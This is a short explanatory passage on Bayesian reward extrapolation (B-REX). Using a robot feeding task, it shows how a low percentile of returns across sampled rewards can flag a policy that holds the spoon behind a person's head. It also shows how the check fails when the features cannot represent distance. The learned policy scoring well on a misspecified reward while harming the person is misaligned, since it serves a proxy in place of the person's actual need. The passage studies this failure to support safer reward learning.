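To evaluate a policy, the algorithm calculates its return under every sampled reward, then computes a low percentile of those returns as well as their average. Suppose the samples for the feeding task are split evenly between the true reward and the signed-difference reward. Holding the spoon 20 cm behind the head then earns −20 under the true reward and +20 under the signed-difference reward, while holding it at the mouth earns 0 under both. The average return is 0 for both policies, but the fifth percentile is −20 for the first and 0 for the second. That difference would be grounds for rejecting the first policy or asking a person about it.

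The warning appears only if the features can represent both rewards. If the frozen features include the signed difference but nothing that indicates the distance, every sampled reward will be wrong in the same way, and B-REX will assign high confidence to a policy that puts the spoon behind the person's head.
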